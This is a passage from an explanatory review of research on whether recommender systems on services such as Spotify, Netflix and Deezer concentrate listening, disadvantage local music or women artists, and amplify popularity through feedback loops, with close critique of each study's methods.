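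More overlap tends to mean more concentration, by the formula above, but this similarity score adjusts for how varied each person's library is, so it can rise while B stays the same or falls. The researchers also had no control over who installed the add-on. They matched the two groups on past behaviour, such as library size and monthly downloads, but people may have installed it just when their taste was changing. The add-on was also an unusual recommender because it judged similarity mostly from information about the music and gave listening patterns only about 10% of the weight. This observational study is consistent with Fleder and Hosanagar's argument but does not prove it.

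A randomised field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar (2019) is better evidence of cause. According to the summary in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020), introducing a recommender made total consumption less diverse, while each person's consumption stayed as varied as before or became slightly more varied. The row with the shared star shows the same pattern.

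### Compared with a popularity chart

A service that dropped its recommender would probably show listeners a list of popular music instead. Fleder and Hosanagar point out that recommenders can increase diversity if they replace best-seller lists, which favour popular products even more.

Spotify ran a related experiment with podcasts in April and May 2019, which Holtz and colleagues analysed. It covered 852,937 paying subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on Spotify. Everyone saw a row of ten podcasts on the home screen. For one group, a neural network chose the podcasts based on each person's music listening and demographic details. The other group saw the ten podcasts most popular with people of their own gender, age group and country.

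Personalisation increased podcast plays by 29%, mostly by attracting people who would otherwise not have played any. Among people who played at least one podcast, each person's listening was about 12% less diverse with personalised recommendations. But people's listening also became less alike, so total listening was about 6% more diverse.

Spotify assigned people to the groups at random, so personalisation caused the changes in plays and in total diversity. The figure for individuals is less certain, because personalisation also changed which people played any podcasts. Holtz and colleagues measured diversity across 13 categories, such as comedy and true crime, which is a bigger limitation for anyone interested in creators. If every comedy listener had switched to the same comedy show, the measure would not have changed.

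### A model of Spotify with different recommenders

No public experiment has replaced Spotify's music recommender with a chart, but Schnidman (2026), in *Playing to the Algorithm*, estimates what would happen to hit songs if Spotify did so. The estimate comes from an economic model with four steps:

1. Using 100,000 listening sessions from the summer of 2018, Schnidman estimates how traits such as length, tempo and danceability affect the chance that a listener plays a song for at least 30 seconds, and the chance that Spotify recommends it.
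2. The model uses these chances to predict three years of revenue for each of 749 songs that came out in the first nine months of 2018 and reached Spotify's Top 200.
3. Schnidman subtracts a typical record-label profit margin from the predicted revenue to infer what each song cost to make and promote. The median is $1.9 million.
4. The model then swaps in a different recommender, predicts revenue again, and keeps a song only if the revenue covers the typical cost of a song of that kind.

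Schnidman tries two replacements for the recommender. Random recommendations represent having no recommender. Popularity-only recommendations, which favour songs in proportion to their share of listening, resemble the charts of the old iTunes store or what a service might recommend if it were banned from using personal data.

| | Random | Popularity only |
|---|---|---|
| Songs still profitable, out of 749 | 501 | 297 |
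| Gross profit margin on those songs | 35.6% | 27.7% |
| Average length of profitable songs | 210 seconds | 209 seconds |
| Average length of unprofitable songs | 202 seconds | 206 seconds |
| Change in listeners' welfare | −1.9% | −5.3% |

The popularity-only version is the worst for listeners and results in the fewest songs. It raises the expected profit of some songs and lowers that of others, which Schnidman calls a superstar effect. The profit margins are weak evidence of this effect, because they are even higher with random recommendations, and in both cases they rise partly because the weakest songs have dropped out of the average.

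The model probably overstates how many songs depend on the present recommender, and its counts of profitable songs may be inaccurate. Labels released all 749 songs, presumably expecting to cover their costs, but the model can class a song as a loss-maker just because it was cheaper to produce than most songs like it.

With random recommendations, songs that stay profitable average 8 seconds longer than those that don't. Schnidman reports this gap as the increase in average song length, but removing the unprofitable songs raises the average only from about 207 seconds to 210. With popularity-only recommendations, the difference in length between the two groups is not statistically significant. The groups differ much more in tempo. With random recommendations, the profitable songs average 140 beats per minute and the others 94.

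Songs on the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart, have shortened by much more than this. Schnidman finds that they became about 40 seconds shorter between 2010 and 2018, as streaming and recommenders arrived. This is only a correlation, and labels had another reason to shorten songs, because any play over 30 seconds earns the same royalty.

The welfare figures compare the value to listeners of all 749 songs with that of the songs that remain. They are in abstract units that Schnidman cannot convert to dollars. They also leave out much of what people might want from a recommender, because they do not count the time listeners waste on badly chosen songs.

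The weakest part of the model is its version of Spotify's recommender. Schnidman used the songs people played to the end to estimate what the recommender favours. Short songs are easier to finish, so this method could make the recommender seem to favour short songs when it doesn't. The song traits also explain less than 1% of the variation by the paper's measure of fit, probably because the real system relies heavily on listening patterns.

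For most artists, it matters more that the model includes only songs that reached the Top 200, which leaves out a newcomer with 5,000 streams. The results suggest that Spotify's recommender supports a wider range of hits than a chart would, but Schnidman leaves the effect on inequality between artists to future research.

### Compared with an older recommender

Services update their recommenders all the time, and the updates can change who gets attention. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, measured this on Netflix. In an experiment covering more than 8.5 million people over 60 days in early 2025, Netflix froze the recommender for one group of subscribers and gave another group every update as it came out. The updates were routine engineering work, such as changing the model's design or the weights given to plays and thumbs-up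 ratings, and none was meant to promote titles of a particular popularity.

The updated recommender showed the most popular 5% of titles less often and mostly replaced them with titles in the next 45%. The bottom half of the catalogue gained very little. The updates lowered the HHI, a measure of concentration, by 5.7% for recommendations and by 1.2% for plays. They also raised viewing hours by 0.37% and the number of different titles people watched by 1.2%.

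Aridor and colleagues explain the result with a model in which the recommender suggests a hit when it has too little data to tell who would like a less popular title. A better algorithm needs less data to make that match. Moderately popular titles benefit most, because there is enough data to match them to the right viewers and enough viewers who want them. Hits already reach the people who like them best, and the most obscure titles still have too little data.

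The effects look small, but they come from about two months of work. Aridor and colleagues cite an estimate that going back to matrix factorisation, the family of methods that includes ALS, would lead people to watch something on 4% fewer days. The updates in the experiment increased the number of days by 0.21%, about a twentieth as much.

The experiment was on video, but the explanation does not depend on anything specific to film or television. Aridor and colleagues expect it to hold in markets such as music, where people choose from a large catalogue at no extra cost per item, tastes differ, and there are hits to fall back on. ALS has the same weakness they describe, since it gives low scores to artists with few plays, so better music recommenders could plausibly help artists of middling popularity too.

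The gains for musicians might be smaller, however. Recommendations account for about 80% of viewing on Netflix. In Schnidman's sample of Spotify sessions from 2018, algorithmic playlists and radio supplied only 14% of plays, though that share may have grown since. Music catalogues also contain millions of songs, many of which have hardly any plays, and Netflix titles with hardly any views gained almost nothing.

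The experiment also doesn't show whether Netflix's recommender concentrates viewing more than having no recommender would, because an update can reduce a bias without removing it. All six researchers worked for Netflix, which has an interest in showing that its recommender helps titles beyond a few hits.

### Compared with what listeners choose for themselves

In Schnidman's sample, 64% of plays were organic, meaning they came from search or listeners' own collections. Another 21% came from editorial playlists and charts. The sample includes only sessions of at least ten songs, so the shares for all listening may differ.

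In a 2020 study, Anderson and colleagues compared algorithmic and self-directed listening on Spotify. According to Holtz and colleagues' summary of the results, people's listening was more diverse when they chose the music themselves. People who diversified their listening over time did so by moving away from algorithmic recommendations. People with more diverse listening were also less likely to leave Spotify and more likely to start paying for it.

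These findings are descriptive. Someone might put on algorithmic radio to keep a steady mood while working and choose their own music when they want a change. The algorithm would then be associated with narrow listening because of when people use it. People who grow more curious about music might also start searching more, and their curiosity would then explain both the extra variety and the move away from algorithms.

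Even if algorithms narrow each person's listening, total listening does not necessarily become more concentrated. A recommender could steer one person to Brazilian jazz and another to Norwegian metal, and artists in both genres might do better than if both people listened to chart hits. Holtz and colleagues' podcast experiment shows that individual and total diversity can move in opposite directions on the same service.

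### Compared with editors' playlists

Will Page, a former chief economist of Spotify, concluded in a 2025 report for the Australia Institute, a think tank, that streaming algorithms were "killing" Australian music. His main evidence was that the number of Australian acts among the 10,000 artists most streamed in Australia fell by 30% between 2021 and 2024. To explain the fall, Page suggests that algorithms may recognise language but ignore geography.

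The 30% figure covers all listening on services such as Spotify, YouTube and Amazon, including music people searched for, so it cannot show how much of the decline algorithms caused. It also counts artists rather than plays, so Australian music's share of streams could have held steady if a few acts grew while many smaller ones fell out of the top 10,000.

*Is Spotify's AI 'killing' Australian music?* (Malik and Morrow, 2026) compared the contents of 5,000 Spotify playlists, some made by editors and some by algorithms. The playlists were collected in February 2025 from Australia and six other English-speaking countries, and covered 2.27 million tracks and 12,333 artists. The algorithmic playlists had only a quarter as many distinct tracks as the editorial ones and were less likely to include local music. In every country, the algorithmic playlists closely resembled the American ones.

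Malik and Morrow found no evidence that algorithms were "killing" Australian music, but they concluded that algorithms make it harder for less-established artists to break through. The Victorian Music Development Office, a public agency that supports the state's music industry, commissioned and funded the research, and Morrow is affiliated with the campaign group Save Our Arts. Both organizations support Australian musicians, which is a reason to examine the method closely but doesn't make the counts wrong.

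The comparison is descriptive, and the one-quarter figure depends on how many playlists of each kind were in the sample and how long they were, which Malik and Morrow's article does not report. The figure also weights all playlists equally, regardless of how many listeners they have. Editors may be asked to make playlists for more genres and occasions, which might explain their wider selection without any difference between human and algorithmic judgement.

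The design also can't separate the effect of an artist's nationality from that of their popularity. Established artists made 77% of the American tracks in the sample but 22% of the Australian ones. An algorithm with no bias against Australians could still recommend few of them if it favours established artists, as many algorithms do in offline tests. A remedy that boosts Australian music might mainly help its existing stars, while one that boosts less-established artists would also help obscure Americans.

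Malik and Morrow also describe a loop in which exposure makes popular artists more popular. Their data come from a single month, so they could not observe the loop.

### Local music in France, Germany and Brazil

Research on local music elsewhere is less consistent. In 2022, Lesota and others tested two algorithms on listening data from Last.fm. A neural network called NeuMF recommended less music from listeners' own countries than they had been playing. ItemKNN, which compares songs by a fixed formula, recommended more local music in most countries.

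Matrosova, Louail and colleagues repeated the test in *Do Recommender Systems Promote Local Music?* (2024), using about 4 million Deezer plays from March 2019. The plays came from 30,000 randomly chosen users, a third each from France, Germany and Brazil. For each user, they subtracted the share of local music in past listening from the share in the recommendations, then averaged the differences. With the earlier study's set-up and ten recommendations per user, both algorithms this time recommended more local music than users had been playing, in all three countries.

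Last.fm and Deezer listeners had quite different tastes. Last.fm attracts music enthusiasts, mostly English speakers. The songs its French users played most were largely old British alternative rock, such as Radiohead's "Karma Police", while the French top ten on Deezer was mainly recent pop and rap, much of it French. In Brazil, local music's share of plays was 2.5 times as high on Deezer as on Last.fm. The Last.fm sample also had only 254 French users, compared with 10,000 on Deezer.

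The results also depended on choices that might seem like technical details. On the Last.fm data, NeuMF changed from favouring foreign music in Germany to favouring local music when the researchers trained it only on German listeners. The length of the recommendation list and random variation between training runs could also reverse the result.

The results also depended on how local music was defined. Matrosova and colleagues tried three sets of labels, and French artists' share of labelled plays in France ranged from 34%, based on where artists came from, to 50%, based on where they mainly worked. In Germany, NeuMF was biased towards local music when artists were labelled by origin and against it when they were labelled by where they mainly worked. In Brazil, no source had labels for more than 41% of plays. The most stable finding was that Brazil had the strongest bias towards local music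 in almost every version of the test.

The tests can't show what Deezer's own recommender did to local music. Matrosova and colleagues ran standard algorithms offline, and their baseline of past listening already included plays that Deezer had recommended. But the results count against Page's explanation as a general rule. Neither algorithm had information about where artists came from, yet both often favoured local music, presumably because people in the same country tend to play the same artists.

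Australia may still be different. Australians share a language and many favourite artists with much larger American and British audiences, so an algorithm trained on everyone's plays might push them, but not Brazilians, towards American music. A service could test this by giving a random group of Australians a recommender trained only on Australian listening and comparing what they play with what other Australians play.

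## Do recommenders give women less exposure than listeners do?

Women get roughly a quarter of the listening on large streaming services, and most of the evidence suggests that recommenders give them about the same share. Recommenders carry over an existing imbalance more than they add to it. Some systems give women more than listeners do and others give them less, however, and four studies seem to contradict each other:

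- Shakespeare, Porcaro and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Artist Gender Bias in Music Recommendation*, found that collaborative filtering gave women a smaller share of recommendations than they had of listeners' histories.
- Ferraro and colleagues found that ALS gave women almost the same share as past listening did, about 25%. Yet the first woman came at position 6.77 on average, counting from 0, and the first man at 0.61.
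- Epps-Darling and colleagues found that women and mixed-gender groups had a slightly larger share of Spotify's programmed streams (23.55%) than of its organic ones (21.75%).
- Aguiar, Waldfogel and Waldfogel (2021), in *Playlisting Favorites*, found that Spotify's editors ranked new songs by women higher than the songs' later streams justified.

Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from differences in which acts they count as women, which system they test and what they compare it with.

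### Counting bands changes the result

Shakespeare's and Ferraro's teams both used the LFM-1b listening logs from Last.fm. Ferraro's team kept only solo artists, while Shakespeare's team included bands and labelled each one by the gender of most of its members. Leaving out bands removes the five most-played male acts in Shakespeare's version of the data (Radiohead, the Beatles, Pink Floyd, Daft Punk and Metallica) but none of the five most-played female acts (Lana Del Rey, Lady Gaga, Rihanna, Björk and Madonna).

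This can reverse the effect of popularity bias. Recommending the most popular acts to everyone reduced women's exposure more than any other method Shakespeare and colleagues tried, but it increased women's exposure when Ferraro and colleagues did the same with solo artists.

The gain was largest when Ferraro's team recommended songs instead of artists. Recommending the 100 most popular songs gave women 66.66% of the slots, but those slots went to only 130 tracks. ALS gave women 28.99% of the slots, spread over 18,825 tracks. Across 112,291 listeners, each recommended track by a woman appeared in an average of about 57,600 lists under the popularity method and 173 under ALS. The popularity lists were also only a tenth as accurate as ALS's. A service could raise women's share by favouring hits even more strongly, but almost all the women on it would lose exposure.

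### Does collaborative filtering exaggerate listeners' preferences?

Shakespeare and colleagues measured the change between what people had played and what an algorithm recommended:

bias disparity = (women's share of recommendations − women's share of histories) / women's share of histories

If women are 20% of the artists in people's listening histories and 15% of those recommended, the disparity is −0.25. The researchers calculated this disparity for about 12,000 listeners from each of two Last.fm datasets. All four methods they tested gave women a smaller share of recommendations than they had in the histories, and men a larger one. The shift was smallest for the two collaborative filtering methods, UserKNN and NMF.

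They then repeated the test using only listeners for whom women made up more than 60% of the artists they played, which left just 100 people in one dataset and 400 in the other. This time the algorithms recommended even more women than these listeners had been playing, and UserKNN exaggerated the preference more than NMF did. The algorithms evidently push recommendations towards whichever gender dominates the listening they learn from, which is men in the full data, rather than having a built-in preference for men.

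In an unusual design, the researchers hid ten artists from each listener's history, and each personalised algorithm ranked those ten and recommended the top five. The listener had played all ten, so a fall in women's share suggests that the algorithm ranked women lower among artists the person already liked. For the same reason, the test provides little evidence about which new artists people would discover.

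Part of the fall could come from the way it is calculated, because people with long histories count for more in the combined histories than in the combined recommendations. Suppose one listener has played 100 artists, 30 of them women, and another has played 20, two of them women. Their combined histories are 27% women. If each gets five recommendations that on average match the share of women in their own history, women will make up 30% of one list and 10% of the other, or 20% overall. The formula gives a drop of a quarter, although neither person's share has changed. This error would arise if people with longer histories played a larger share of women, but the paper does not report whether they do.

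### Why the first woman comes so late

In Ferraro and colleagues' lists, the first woman appeared at position 6.77 on average, whereas random order would put her at about 3. ALS may cause the extra delay by ranking women below men within a listener's list, or by recommending many women to some listeners and hardly any to others. The first man's position helps to distinguish these explanations. If ALS simply moved women down in everyone's list, the first man would appear earlier than the 0.34 expected from random order. He appeared later, at 0.61, so some lists must open with several women, while in others the first woman appears very late.

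Differences between lists could even account for the whole gap. In this invented example, the order within each list is random, so there is no demotion at all:

| Listeners | Women's share of their lists | Average position of first woman | Average position of first man |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8% | 11.5 | 0.09 |
| 40% | 33% | 2.0 | 0.49 |
| 10% | 80% | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| Everyone in the example | 25.2% | 6.6 | 0.64 |
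| *ALS in the Last.fm data* | *25.4%* | *6.8* | *0.61* |

The average wait is a poor guide to a typical list because listeners with few women in their lists raise it so much. When women's share is p, the expected wait is (1 − p)/p, which grows very quickly as p approaches zero. In an article for The Conversation, the researchers wrote that users "had to wait until song seven or eight" to hear a woman. But in the example, which has almost the same average, about half of listeners get a woman in the first three slots.

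The results for songs support the same conclusion. On average, the first song by a woman came at position 24.9 and the first by a man at 4.7, compared with about 2.4 and 0.4 in random order. Both came roughly ten times later than they would in random order. Yet for 17% of listeners, the first song was by a woman and was one they had played.

People's tastes vary a lot. Shakespeare and colleagues found that for about 80% of Last.fm listeners, women made up less than a fifth of the artists they played. But very few listeners mostly played women, whereas a tenth do in the example. Leaving out bands would raise that number, and ALS may also exaggerate individual preferences in both directions, which would make lists more uneven without changing women's overall share.

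Some demotion is still likely, given how the algorithms in Shakespeare and colleagues' test ranked artists that people already played. Ferraro and colleagues published their code, so other researchers could check for demotion by shuffling each listener's list many times and recalculating the averages. If the first woman came earlier in the shuffled lists than in the real ones, the difference would be due to demotion.

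### What people hear on Spotify

Epps-Darling and colleagues studied what people played on Spotify over 30 days from early April 2020. The share of women and mixed-gender groups was 1.8 percentage points higher in programmed listening, which Spotify recommended, than in organic listening, which listeners chose themselves. This is evidence against the idea that Spotify's recommendations, taken together, gave women less exposure than listeners' own choices did.

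People may use playlists for different kinds of music than they choose themselves, so the gap doesn't show that the recommendations favoured women over similar men. About 40% of pop streams in the sample involved a woman, compared with 5% of hip-hop streams. If people played only these two genres, in equal amounts, when choosing for themselves, women's share of those streams would be 22.5%. If playlists were 55% pop and 45% hip-hop, women's share of playlist streams would be 24.25%. That difference is almost exactly the gap Epps-Darling and colleagues found, and it requires no change in how the service treats women within either genre.

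Programmed streams also combine the choices of editors and algorithms, which can differ in how much music by women they include. In *Music Demographics, Accountability and Short Blasts of Finnish Metal* (2018), Glenn McDonald, who then worked at Spotify, reported that its editorial playlists had a higher share of music by women than listeners' direct choices did, because the editors had made a deliberate effort. Discover Weekly, a personalised playlist of unfamiliar songs, had a notably lower share.

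Later figures on McDonald's page *Spotify Listening Patterns by Gender* show the same weakness in Discover Weekly. The Lumberjack (2025), a student newspaper, dates the figures to 2023.

| Type of listening | Share from women or mixed-gender acts |
|---|---|
| Music people chose themselves | 23.1% |
| Editorial playlists | 23.2% |
| Discover Weekly | 19.7% |
| All listening by women | 31.9% |
| All listening by men | 19.2% |

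The editors' advantage had almost disappeared, but Discover Weekly still gave women 3.4 points less than listeners did. Perhaps more men than women use it, but if its users have average tastes for their gender, men would have to account for about 96% of its streams to explain the whole gap.

McDonald's explanation is that Discover Weekly learns which songs appear together in people's playlists, and men make more and longer playlists than women. Men's tastes would then have an outsized influence on everyone's recommendations. Discover Weekly's purpose may also matter, because a system that looks for unfamiliar songs will pass over the female stars people already know, and those stars account for much of the listening that goes to female artists.

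### Do recommendations change what people choose?

Epps-Darling and colleagues also tested whether people who heard more women in programmed playlists chose more women for themselves. They measured women's share of the organic, algorithmic and editorial streams of each of 200,000 paying subscribers in the United States over 28 days in 2018. They then used a regression to predict each listener's organic share from the other two shares and the listener's age, gender and favourite genre.

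The relationship was moderate and positive, and the model explained about 37% of the variation between listeners. The link with algorithmic playlists was stronger for male listeners than for female listeners, and stronger for people in their twenties than for those over 45. A 10-point rise in women's share of those playlists went with a rise in organic listening that was 0.76 points larger for male listeners than for female listeners.

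This is weak evidence that recommendations change people's choices. The researchers measured both kinds of listening over the same 28 days, and Spotify's algorithms learn from what people choose. Someone who loves female singers will search for them and also get more of them in algorithmic playlists, even if the playlists don't influence their choices. *Much Ado About Gender* (Pinney, Raj and colleagues, 2023), a review of how researchers use gender data, describes the finding as a link to increases in "later" listening, which the original study's design can't support. An experiment that recommended more music by women to a random group of listeners would show whether recommendations change what people choose.

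### Did Spotify's editors rank women too low?

Aguiar and colleagues studied New Music Friday, a Spotify playlist chosen by editors rather than a personalised recommender. In 2017, the editors chose 50 new songs a week for each country's version, and everyone in a country saw the same list. Each song kept its rank for seven days. The researchers used the top 20 places in 26 countries from April to December, a total of 14,747 entries.

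A simple way to look for bias would be to compare the ranks of songs by women and men with similar past success. But editors may know things about a song that researchers can't measure. Aguiar and colleagues therefore used an outcome test, which judges the editors' decisions by what happened afterwards:

1. Treat a song's rank as the editors' forecast of its appeal. Over 80% of the songs ranked first reached their country's daily top 200, compared with about 25% of those ranked tenth. Exposure from the playlist caused only about half of the link between rank and success, so the rest reflects the editors' skill at spotting popular songs.
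2. Compare songs by women with songs by men at the same rank. They had the same position on the list, so the effect of that position should not distort the comparison.
3. See which group gets more streams. If women's songs do better than men's at the same rank, the editors ranked women too low. If women's songs do worse, the editors ranked them too high.
4. Convert the difference into places on the list.

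Women's songs had log streams 0.682 lower than men's songs at the same rank. Moving down one place lowered log streams by 0.488, so women's songs were ranked about 1.4 places higher than men's songs with the same streams. This advantage appeared only in places 11 to 20. Songs on independent labels had an advantage of about two places over those on major labels.

The same data can be used to estimate how much editors seemed to value streams of songs by women and by men. In Aguiar and colleagues' model, a song with appeal ℓ at rank r gets ℓAe^(Br) streams, where A is positive and B is negative, so a song gets fewer streams the lower it is on the list. Editors who want as many streams as possible rank songs by ℓ alone. If they value a stream of a woman's song ψ times as much as a stream of a man's, they multiply ℓ by ψ for women's songs before ranking.

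Suppose that men's songs average 120,000 streams at rank 1 and 95,000 at rank 3, and women's songs average 90,000 at rank 2. If editors rank songs by streams but multiply women's streams by ψ, then 90,000ψ must be more than 95,000 and less than 120,000, which puts ψ between about 1.06 and 1.33. The researchers looked for the value of ψ that best satisfied all such conditions over the 20 ranks. Editors behaved as if women's streams were worth roughly 10% more than men's (between 8% and 17%, depending on the measure), and independent labels' streams at least 40% more than major labels'.

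### What the outcome test counts as bias

Aguiar and colleagues use the stream-maximising baseline, which counts any departure from the ranking that would produce the most streams as bias. If listeners skip women's songs out of prejudice, editors count as biased in favour of women unless they rank women lower for that reason. Women could therefore still be getting too little exposure by another standard. Their songs filled only 21% of the places studied, and the test doesn't cover how editors chose which songs to rank.

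The test can also find bias where there is none, because a rank shows which song the editors thought was better but not by how much. Take two weeks of an invented list:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | Man, 1,000,000 streams | Woman, 400,000 streams |
| Rank 2 | Woman, 100,000 streams | Man, 150,000 streams |

Even if the editors put the more appealing song first both times, the woman's song at each rank would have fewer streams than the man's, so the test would show favouritism towards women. This could happen if the biggest hits were mostly by men. It is unlikely to explain the whole result, because such hits tend to be near the top of the list, where Aguiar and colleagues found no clear gender gap.

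The data on streams are limited too. The researchers could see a song's streams only on days when it was in a country's top 200, and they counted all other days as zero. About 65% of entries never reached the top 200, so the test mostly measures who had a hit. A woman whose song was streamed steadily but stayed just below the top 200 would be counted as having no streams.

The result for independent labels depended on the method. When the researchers instead compared songs with similar past success and musical traits, independent songs appeared to be about one place too low rather than two places too high. Women appeared to have an advantage under both methods.

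### Genre and the supply of women

A recommender that matches people's favourite genres will reproduce the gender balance of those genres. In Epps-Darling and colleagues' Spotify sample, all-female acts had 0.7% of metal streams and mixed-gender groups had 7%, so a metal fan could hear almost no women even if the recommender treated every metal act equally.

In *Tracking Gendered Streams*, Eriksson and Johansson (2017) tested Spotify with 288 automated accounts, half registered as men and half as women. Each account played ten chart songs from one of four genres. An account's registered gender made no clear difference to its recommendations, but the genre it played did. Women were 7% of the artists recommended to rock accounts, 10% for R&B and hip-hop, 15% for dance and 30% for gospel. They did not compare these figures with the songs the accounts had played or with Spotify's catalogue, so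 the study can't show whether the recommender added to the imbalance.

A genre's shortage of women does not always plausibly explain how few of them a recommender suggests. SongData's *Reflecting on Spotify's Recommender System* discusses the country singer Martina McBride, who refreshed Spotify's country recommendations 14 times and kept getting men. If each refresh showed ten songs and women made just 5% of them, in random order, 140 songs in a row by men would occur less than once in a thousand attempts. A few lists like that would also push the average position of the first woman much further down the list.

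Women are scarcer at some levels of popularity than at others. Epps-Darling and colleagues had professionals label the gender of 1,330 acts by hand across six levels, each with ten times the streams of the level below. Women, non-binary artists and mixed-gender groups made up a larger share of acts at the entry level than in the middle. Solo women were more common again among the superstars. If the sample was spread evenly, each level had only about 220 acts, so the exact shares are uncertain.

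Recommenders could cause this pattern, but so could record labels' spending, radio, touring or women leaving the business earlier. A service that measures only women's total share of streams could miss the pattern, because a few female superstars' streams can offset a shortage of women among moderately popular artists.

### Missing labels

Researchers often don't know an artist's gender. In LFM-1b, Shakespeare and colleagues could identify gender for only 27% of artists, even with bands included. Epps-Darling and colleagues had labels for about 86% of streams, but the team labelling artists by hand found no information on at least 300 further acts. Little-known artists are the hardest to label, so these studies provide especially little evidence about women who most need to be discovered.

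Missing labels could also hide or create small differences. Suppose that 14% of both programmed and organic streams on Spotify had no label. The 1.8-point gap in women's share would disappear if their share were 11 points higher among unlabelled organic streams than among unlabelled programmed ones. There is no evidence of such a difference, but the gap is small enough to make this explanation possible.

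The result also depends on which songs count as being by women. In their main analysis, Aguiar and colleagues counted a song if its only artist was female, or if its first two named acts were each female or mixed. When they counted every song with a woman as either of the first two acts, the extra weight that editors gave to women fell from 8–17% to 0–3%. The apparent advantage therefore belonged mainly to songs led entirely by women or mixed groups, rather than to men's songs that featured a woman.

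Most of these studies report no results for non-binary artists. Shakespeare and colleagues left them out because there were too few, and Spotify's large dataset put them in the same category as artists of unknown gender. The wider field has paid little attention to creators' gender at all. Pinney and colleagues examined 598 papers on search and recommendation from 2017 to 2021, and only five dealt mainly with the gender of the people who supply the content.

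### Newer figures

Women recorded the two most-streamed songs in the United States in the first half of 2026, according to ArtistDirect's *Women Dominate Luminates 2026 Midyear Streaming and Radio Charts* (2026). Ella Langley's "Choosin' Texas" had nearly 571 million plays, and Olivia Dean's "Man I Need" had just over 340 million. Langley is a country singer, so women can become stars even in a genre known for sidelining them.

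Women's share of all listening is much smaller. On Deezer, it was 26% of listening time in September 2025 (Deezer, 2025) and 27% in February 2026 (Deezer, 2026). Deezer's audience is not the American one, so the two sets of figures don't conflict, but the gap shows why a chart is a bad measure of how women in general are doing. Deezer's percentages combine recommended music with music people chose. To show whether its recommender helps or hurts women, the company would have to publish the two separately, preferably broken down by genre and artist popularity.

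## What happens when a recommender learns from its own recommendations?

Most of the offline tests described so far trained a system once, on a fixed log. A working service keeps retraining its recommender, and each new log includes plays that earlier recommendations produced. Researchers call this cycle a feedback loop.

A feedback loop can turn an artist's small, accidental lead into a large one. It tends to widen the gap between artists if the recommender already exaggerates it, but otherwise the gap can stay steady for many rounds. Most of the evidence comes from simulations in which listeners accept recommendations very readily, and a recent live test on YouTube Music gave a different result from one of those simulations.

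### How a small lead grows

Suppose artists A and B are equally good, in the sense that half of the people offered either one will play it. By luck, A starts with 11 plays and B with 9. In each round, the service fills one slot for each of 20 listeners, which produces 10 new plays on average, and then recounts all plays. The table shows A's average share of all plays under three rules for filling the slots.

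| After round | Every slot to the leader | Slots in proportion to plays | Slots split equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 55.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| 1 | 70.0% | 55.0% | 53.3% |
| 3 | 82.0% | 55.0% | 52.0% |
| 5 | 87.1% | 55.0% | 51.4% |
| 10 | 92.5% | 55.0% | 50.8% |

If the leader gets every slot, B stays at 9 plays. After ten rounds, it looks as if listeners prefer A by twelve to one, but no listener has turned B down, because the service never offered B to anyone. The service would make the same mistake if B were the better artist.

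Sharing slots in proportion to plays keeps A's average share at 55%, because A gets 55% of the slots and therefore 55% of the new plays. A's share in any single run still depends on luck. If the service updates its counts after every play, the process is a Pólya urn, in which a ball is drawn at random and put back with another of the same colour. A's share eventually settles, but at a level nobody can predict. If A starts with 11 plays and B with 9, B ends up ahead about 32% of the time. Early plays have the most influence, with the first new play moving A's share by more than two percentage points and the thousandth by less than a tenth of a point.

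A recommender that ranks artists by score is closest to the first rule, although personalisation softens the effect.

### Early success among real listeners

The best evidence from human listeners comes from the Music Lab experiment, which Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) describe in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. In real life a song is released once, so nobody can see how it would have done with different luck. Music Lab released the same 48 songs, all by little-known bands, to several separate groups of people.

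The researchers recruited 14,341 participants, mostly through a website popular with teenagers. Each person could listen to songs from a menu, rate them and download them. A fifth of the participants, the independent group, chose without any information about other people. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to one of eight "worlds", where they saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Each of the two experiments had about 700 people in every world and 1,400 in the independent group.

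In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a random order for each person, so popular songs had no advantage in position. In the second, the worlds listed songs from most to least downloaded, which is close to how a popularity-based recommender would work if it retrained after every download.

In both experiments, all eight worlds had a higher Gini coefficient than the independent group, and the inequality was greater in the second experiment. Success was also harder to predict, as a song's share of downloads varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. The researchers used a song's success in the independent group as a measure of its quality. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

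The typical participant listened to only one song and downloaded none, so a place at the top of the menu was valuable. The loop made hits bigger, but inequality levelled off as more people joined, and no song took the whole market. Salganik and colleagues concluded that extra participants would probably not have changed the results much.

The second experiment can't separate the effect of a song's position from the effect of seeing its download count. Someone listening to a personalised playlist may be affected only by position. The comparison between the two experiments is also weaker than the comparisons within them, because 36% of participants in the first experiment were female, compared with 74% in the second.

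In a follow-up study, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts inverted the apparent popularity of songs in a similar online market with 12,207 participants, so that unpopular songs looked popular and popular songs looked unpopular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the inversion did not become real for the market as a whole.

### Loops that widen a gap and loops that preserve it

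Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, give a short argument for why retraining makes popularity bias worse. Suppose a log of D plays has an average popularity of P, and the recommended items have a higher average, P + θ. If people play K of the recommendations, the average popularity in the new log is

P + Kθ / (D + K)

For example, if a log of 1,000 plays has an average popularity of 5%, adding 100 recommended plays with an average of 8% raises the log's average to about 5.3%. The system then trains on the new log, and its next recommendations start from this higher average.

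The argument depends on θ being positive, meaning that the recommendations are more popular on average than the plays in the log. If θ is zero, recommended plays do not change the average. So retraining can amplify a bias the recommender already has, but this argument is no reason to expect retraining to create one.

Mansoury and colleagues simulated 20 rounds of recommendation and retraining, using 6,040 people's ratings of 3,706 films. With all three algorithms they tried, the average popularity of the recommendations rose and the number of different films recommended fell. The recorded tastes of female users, who had supplied a quarter of the ratings, also drifted further from their starting point than men's did.

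The increase in popularity was steepest for BPR, which had shown almost no popularity bias in Lesota and colleagues' one-off test on music. A test on a fixed log may miss a bias that emerges with retraining. But the difference could also come from the data, because the simulation never added the same film to a person's history twice, whereas people often replay their favourite songs.

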